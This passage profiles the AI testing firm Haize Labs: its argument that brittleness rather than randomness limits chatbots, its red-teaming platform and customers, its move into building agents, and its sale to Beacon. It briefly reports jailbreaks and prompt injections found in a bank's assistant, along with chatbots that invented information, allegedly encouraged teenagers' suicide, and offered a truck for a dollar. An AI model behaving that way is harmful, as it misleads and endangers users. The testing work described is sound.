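In his 2025 talk, Tang also explained why he thought businesses needed this testing. He said developers could build an impressive demonstration over a weekend but struggled to make it reliable enough for customers. He thought randomness was a fairly minor problem, though people often blame it because a language model can give different answers to the same question. A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, and when developers set it to zero, the model answers the same input in nearly the same way each time.

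He considered brittleness the main obstacle, and setting the temperature to zero doesn't prevent it. A customer might get the right answer to "Can I return this after 30 days?" but the wrong one if the question contains a typo. Repeating the original question a thousand times would never reveal the problem.

Tang's technical name for this was "Lipschitz discontinuity". A function f satisfies the Lipschitz condition if there is a fixed number K such that, for any two inputs x and y,

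distance between f(x) and f(y) ≤ K × distance between x and y.

In other words, the output can change at most K times as much as the input. The function f(x) = 3x meets the condition with K = 3. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 at some point does not meet it for any K, because inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close while their outputs stay 1 apart.

The analogy fits text only loosely. Two different prompts differ by at least one character, so they can't get arbitrarily close. If the output length is also limited, setting K to the largest possible distance between two outputs satisfies the condition for any system, however erratic. It is more useful to ask how much the output changes after a small edit.

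That depends on how one measures distance. Adding "not" to an instruction changes one word but should reverse the result, while translating the instruction often should not affect the result, even though nearly every word changes. Some abrupt changes in the result are also correct. For example, a loan assistant with an income limit should treat applicants just above and just below it differently. A tester therefore needs a judge that can identify which changes should matter. AI Engineer likewise treats Tang's phrase as evocative rather than as a formal claim.

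Tang's distinction between brittleness and randomness is useful, and his 2023 experiments with damaged polygons had shown a similar problem in vision models. His evidence that brittleness is what keeps AI applications out of production is weaker. He mentioned an Air Canada support chatbot that invented information, Character.AI chatbots that he said had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves, and a Chevrolet chatbot that offered a pickup truck for one dollar. These are serious failures, but he didn't compare them with the same systems' answers to slightly reworded questions, so they could equally have come from missing knowledge or poor instructions.

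The argument does expose a weakness in the usual way of testing, where experts write a fixed list of questions and correct answers. An application can pass every question on the list and fail on a rewording of one of them. Haize Labs used its guided search instead, and Tang said an application was "essentially ready for production" if the search used up its budget without finding a failure. That standard is too generous, because the search can miss rare failures and the judge may not recognize others.

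### The platform and its customers

By May 2025 the company was selling these ideas as a platform with four parts. Its home page described Judge as a way to set up judges "calibrated to your use case", Haize as the tool for testing an application, Monitor as the tool for observing the system, and Robustify as the tool for continuing to improve it. Haize Labs promised to get customers' applications out of trials and into production, a broader offer than finding jailbreaks for model developers. Although Tang was speaking in the conference's security track, he said he considered Haize Labs "more of a QA company", meaning quality assurance.

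The home page also carried praise from security specialists. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with outside hackers, wrote that researchers he had worked with were "blown away" by the speed, quality and variety of the attack prompts. Joseph Thacker of the software security firm AppOmni liked that the product had red teaming built in. Like those from Anthropic and AI21, these testimonials include no figures.

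In his talk, Tang described one customer, a bank he called the largest in Hungary, which had built an assistant to calculate loans. The assistant had to follow an 18-line code of conduct. Haize Labs found jailbreaks, prompt injections (inputs containing instructions meant to override the developer's) and situations the code of conduct did not cover. According to Tang, the bank fixed the problems and was then able to release the assistant.

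Another customer, a Fortune 500 bank, wanted AI voice agents to call people about their debts. Haize Labs tested the agents by varying the sound as well as the words, adding background noise and static. According to Tang, the bank said the platform did in five minutes the testing that had taken its staff about three months. The two efforts may have covered different things, and the five minutes presumably excludes setting up the test and reading the results.

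A voice-agent company used Verdict to expand its evaluation of calls. Its judge proposed separate criteria for each case, checked them one at a time, reviewed its own criticism and combined the results. Tang reported a 38 percent increase in agreement with human reviewers, but it is unclear whether the increase was relative or in percentage points. If agreement started at 50 percent, a relative increase would bring it to 69 percent, and an increase in percentage points would bring it to 88 percent. The baseline is also unclear, because Tang compared Verdict with the customer's internal operations teams, while AI Engineer found that a related case study by Haize Labs compared it with a single GPT-4o judge.

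Tang told the audience that the company faced "insurmountable enterprise demand" with a team of four. The Pampam listing makes the same claim about demand and names Air Canada and Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, among the company's signed customers. It also mentions Fortune 500 banks and North America's largest insurers. In September 2026, BetaKit's *Beacon buys New York's Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (2026) named the consulting firm Deloitte among the companies that Haize Labs had helped test, safeguard and improve their AI.

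The customer list is credible, but neither source describes the contracts or the results for Air Canada, Deloitte or Epic Games. Tang had used Air Canada's chatbot as an example of what goes wrong. The airline may have hired Haize Labs to prevent a repeat, or to work on an unrelated system.

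## Building agents and the sale to Beacon, 2026

In May 2025 Haize Labs offered to test and monitor applications its customers had built. By mid-2026 it offered to build them itself. In its job advertisement *Vertical AI Lead*, the company promoted an "agent foundry" whose agents would match or beat human experts in specialised fields. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, often using other software, and a "vertical" is business jargon for a single industry.

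The company reasoned that AI has a "jagged" range of abilities. It wrote that models are superhuman on well-defined benchmarks like the International Math Olympiad but fall short in many real-world domains. It didn't explain the gap, but part of the cause is probably the way models learn. An Olympiad problem contains everything a solver needs, and its answer is easy to check, so developers can train a model on thousands of similar problems. A clerk who handles insurance claims relies on unwritten exceptions, and two experienced clerks may disagree about a decision. Haize Labs had spent much of the previous two years on judges for tasks without an answer key, so moving into agents was a smaller change than it seems.

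The observation about benchmarks is fair, but it doesn't show that a customer needs a specialist to fill the gap. A new general model might fill some of it, and the customer's own engineers could write down the missing rules.

Reliability is also harder to achieve with agents, because errors accumulate. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right 99 percent of the time, and any mistake spoils the task, it will finish about 82 percent of its tasks correctly (0.99^20). A second model that caught and corrected half of the mistakes would raise that to about 90 percent. Haize Labs sold a set of tools to address this problem, called the Reliability Harness. According to AI Engineer, it combined custom agents with supervisor models, simulated and adversarial tests, guardrails, and tools for people to annotate the results.

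The advertised job combined engineering, sales and customer management, and paid $150,000 to $250,000 a year plus shares. The person would "own the P&L" (answer for profit and loss) in each industry, build prototypes in under 24 hours, and use lessons from customers to improve the harness. Haize Labs also wanted someone who accepted that "tech debt is necessary", tech debt being shortcuts in code that somebody must fix later. The requirement is odd for a company selling reliability, though a rough prototype does little harm if it is seriously tested before anyone depends on it.

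### How an engagement ran

AI Engineer lists four stages in the company's work for a customer. The first was a data audit, which would have to establish which records the customer held and whether they included enough examples of good work. Haize Labs next built the agent, then compared it with human experts on cases not used to build it, and finally taught the customer's staff to run it. The company also offered continuing software and services to improve the agent based on its use in production.

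The third stage is the most important. An agent may do well on familiar cases because its builders adjusted it until those cases came out right. Fresh cases remove that advantage, but if the builders change the agent after looking at its failures, they need a new set for a fair result.

A fair comparison also takes more cases than a customer might expect. Suppose an agent gets 90 of 100 unseen cases right and an expert gets 88 right on a separate 100. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

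√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100 + 0.88 × 0.12 / 100) ≈ 0.044, or 4.4 percentage points.

At 95 percent confidence, the agent could therefore be anywhere from about 7 points worse than the expert to 11 points better. Even testing each on 1,000 cases would not quite settle which was better. Giving both the same cases usually helps, since neither can then get easier ones. The customer would still have to look at the kinds of mistake each makes, because an unsure expert tends to ask a colleague, while an agent may carry on.

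In an advertisement, Haize Labs claimed "parity with or better than domain experts" for its agents in general, but it gave no scores and named no field in which it had run the comparison.

### FreeAINYC and TrueBallot

The company also worked for customers who could not have paid those salaries. Its staff worked inside small New York businesses through a free programme called FreeAINYC, according to DevCuration's summary of a Fast Company article. BetaKit reports that Haize Labs helped small businesses, including family restaurants and immigration law firms, to use AI, and that this work was part of what attracted Beacon.

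A restaurant loses a customer if its assistant gives the wrong opening hours, but a law firm's client could lose the right to stay in the country if the firm's assistant gets a filing deadline wrong. Neither kind of business is likely to employ anyone who could design an evaluation. There are no published figures on how many businesses took part or still use what they received, so the programme is better evidence of the company's interests than of its results.

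Tang had also worked with TrueBallot, a company that Beacon owned. TrueBallot runs elections for labour unions, associations, tribal organisations and public bodies, with votes cast in person, by post, online and by phone. According to DevCuration, Fast Company reported that Tang helped TrueBallot move its systems to the cloud, set up new clients and count ballots.

Ballot counting suits a reliability company because people can check the result by recounting and because small errors matter. A system that misreads 0.5 percent of 2,000 ballots gets 10 wrong, enough to reverse a close union election. It is unclear how much of Tang's work there involved AI, since moving software to the cloud may involve none. The project did give Beacon some experience of working with him before it bought his company.

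### What Beacon bought

Nilam Ganenthiran, a former president of the grocery delivery company Instacart, founded Beacon in January 2024. According to The Logic's *Beacon Software raises US$225M to keep buying and AI-ing small tech firms*, Beacon buys firms that make software for niche markets, sends in its own engineers and AI staff to improve the products, and centralises accounting, human resources and other office work to raise profits.

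Investors call this a roll-up. Private equity firms often do something similar and then sell the result, but Beacon promises founders it won't simply resell their businesses after a few years, Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Beacon Software raises US$250M Series B to roll up small business toolmakers*. Dina (2026) reported in *Beacon raises $225M for its 'anti-PE' AI roll-up* that Beacon was buying roughly one business a week.

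When Beacon announced the Haize Labs deal on 17 September 2026, it owned 45 software companies, which served more than 22,000 businesses and institutions. It had owned a little over 30 in June, so it had kept buying about one a week over the summer. BetaKit's *CPPIB takes $50-million USD stake in AI holding firm Beacon Software* (2026) still put the count at 45 on 5 November, so either the buying had slowed or the figure was out of date.

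Haize Labs' staff became Beacon's Applied AI Research Group. Tang became vice president of AI research, in charge of the "AI operating system", a shared set of tools that Beacon installs across its companies. Dina reported that Li moved with him, but Beacon did not announce Li's new position.

Beacon gave the group four priorities, including building AI infrastructure that several companies can reuse and, according to DevCuration, turning each company's expertise into evaluations that define good work in that business. The group will also continuously test, red-team and monitor products before and after they go live. This work is close to what Haize Labs had been selling to outside customers, but it is for Beacon's companies.

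Beacon did not disclose the price. According to DevCuration, neither company has said whether Beacon paid in cash or shares, or whether the staff agreed to stay for a set period. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the sale was a success for the investors or a modest exit for a company that had struggled to grow alone.

General Catalyst led Haize Labs' seed round in 2024. Beacon named it and HarbourVest as leaders of the $225 million round it announced in June 2026, and General Catalyst had also helped lead Beacon's previous round. As an investor in both companies, it could easily have introduced them, though there is no public account of it doing so. It also had less reason than most sellers to push for a high price, because it owned part of the buyer.

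### Beacon's case for the deal

Ganenthiran argued that the fastest way to bring AI to ordinary businesses is through software they already use and trust. In a post quoted by BetaKit, he wrote that the difficulty was making AI dependable enough for daily use, and that Haize Labs did this. Tang said in a statement quoted by Dina that large corporations would have no shortage of AI, and that the harder problem was making it useful for the businesses "where most humans work and receive value".

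Sharing one research team makes financial sense for Beacon's companies. They had a little over $200 million in combined annual revenue by November, BetaKit reported, or about $4.4 million each on average. A single hire at Haize Labs' advertised salary would cost a company of that size 3 to 6 percent of its revenue, before shares and benefits. Few could justify that expense, let alone assemble a team. A shared group can write its testing tools once and use them for all 45 companies.

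The tools may transfer better than the standards. As DevCuration pointed out, a campground booking system and a union election system can share software but not a definition of failure. A shared score could hide failures at individual companies. An agent that averages 95 percent across the 45 companies might score 97 percent at 43 of them and 52 percent at the other two, whose customers would find it useless. Beacon's plan to write evaluations for each business is the right answer, but the work is slow and needs local experts, and Beacon adds businesses quickly.

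Beacon also credits its methods with raising earnings by more than 50 percent in a year. That figure is from before Beacon bought Haize Labs and doesn't separate the effect of AI from the savings on office work, so it only weakly supports buying an AI research team.

Beacon has disclosed no plan for continuing to serve Haize Labs' outside customers, according to Simplify, which lists this among the risks of the deal. The group could keep a few outside contracts, but its stated work is for Beacon's own companies, so a bank that relied on the testing platform would be sensible to look for a replacement.

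### Other buyers of testing companies

Haize Labs was one of several AI testing firms bought in 2026. In March OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, whose tools simulate attacks and compare a model's outputs before and after an update. OpenAI planned to build the tools into Frontier, its platform for business agents, according to Techzine's *OpenAI announces acquisition of AI testing startup Promptfoo*. Anaconda, which supplies tools for the Python programming language, bought another testing firm, Enkrypt AI.

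A week before the Beacon announcement, the legal AI company Harvey said it had bought Guardrails AI, which made open-source guardrails and software for simulating how agents behave. Guardrails AI's founders and team were to join Harvey's product and engineering staff, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised Harvey.

Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, bought Arize to fill a gap in its AI monitoring. Torsten Volk, an analyst quoted by TechTarget, said Dynatrace's existing tools covered standard metrics but did not look at what models produced. Such metrics can show that an agent replied in half a second without crashing, but detecting a wrong answer requires examining the reply itself, which Arize's tools do.

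Rootly, whose software helps engineers respond to breakdowns, gave a similar explanation for buying ThinkHive. Its chief executive said that a wrong answer repeated at scale is also a breakdown, and that most teams can't yet see it. ThinkHive's co-founder Nour Alkhatib compared using AI to judge AI to letting a student mark their own exam. The comparison fits a judge that misses the same errors as the agent, but it overstates the problem when the judge is built from a different model.

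These buyers all build, run or support AI systems, and testing is more useful to them when it is part of their products. Their customers probably benefit, but anyone who wants an outside opinion on those products has fewer firms to ask. Nonprofits such as METR and FAR.AI remain.

### Independence

Haize Labs had never been wholly independent of the companies it tested, because they were its clients. A confidentiality agreement prevented the team from describing its attacks on o1. On The Cognitive Revolution in 2024, Tang said it was too early to say how outside testers should report dangerous findings. A tester who finds something alarming can tell the developer, but a contract may forbid telling a regulator, a rival developer with the same flaw, or the public.

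In December 2026 Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Anthropic and OpenAI had been Haize Labs clients. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls were not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies had to choose their auditors before they knew the standards. Auditing controls also differs from red teaming, because an auditor might check that a company tests its models and acts on the results, while a red team does the testing.

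Tang's group would now be an awkward choice for either job. If it found a serious flaw in a model that Beacon's products used, publishing the flaw could alarm Beacon's customers, and staying silent could leave everyone else exposed. Clients can pressure an outside firm too, but the firm can drop a client and keep its other business, whereas an employee's only comparable option is to resign.

Beacon also has links to OpenAI. Hemmadi reported that Beacon's backers in November 2025 included Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's chief executive of applications. Beacon has also worked with OpenAI on a plan to offer AI training to 500,000 workers. Neither link gives OpenAI control over the research group, but an auditor of OpenAI would need to disclose both.

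Some of this conflict existed before the sale. Once Haize Labs began building agents, it was testing its own work, and it could lose a contract over a poor result. Comparing the agent with human experts on unseen cases is a good safeguard if the customer chooses the cases and marks the answers, but a much weaker one if the builder does.

After Haize Labs tested o1 as an outsider, Tang had no idea what OpenAI had done with his team's findings. At Beacon he runs the system being tested, so he can find out whether anyone has fixed a fault and insist on a fix if not. But he is also now responsible for the system's failures, so he has a reason to hide them as well as to fix them.
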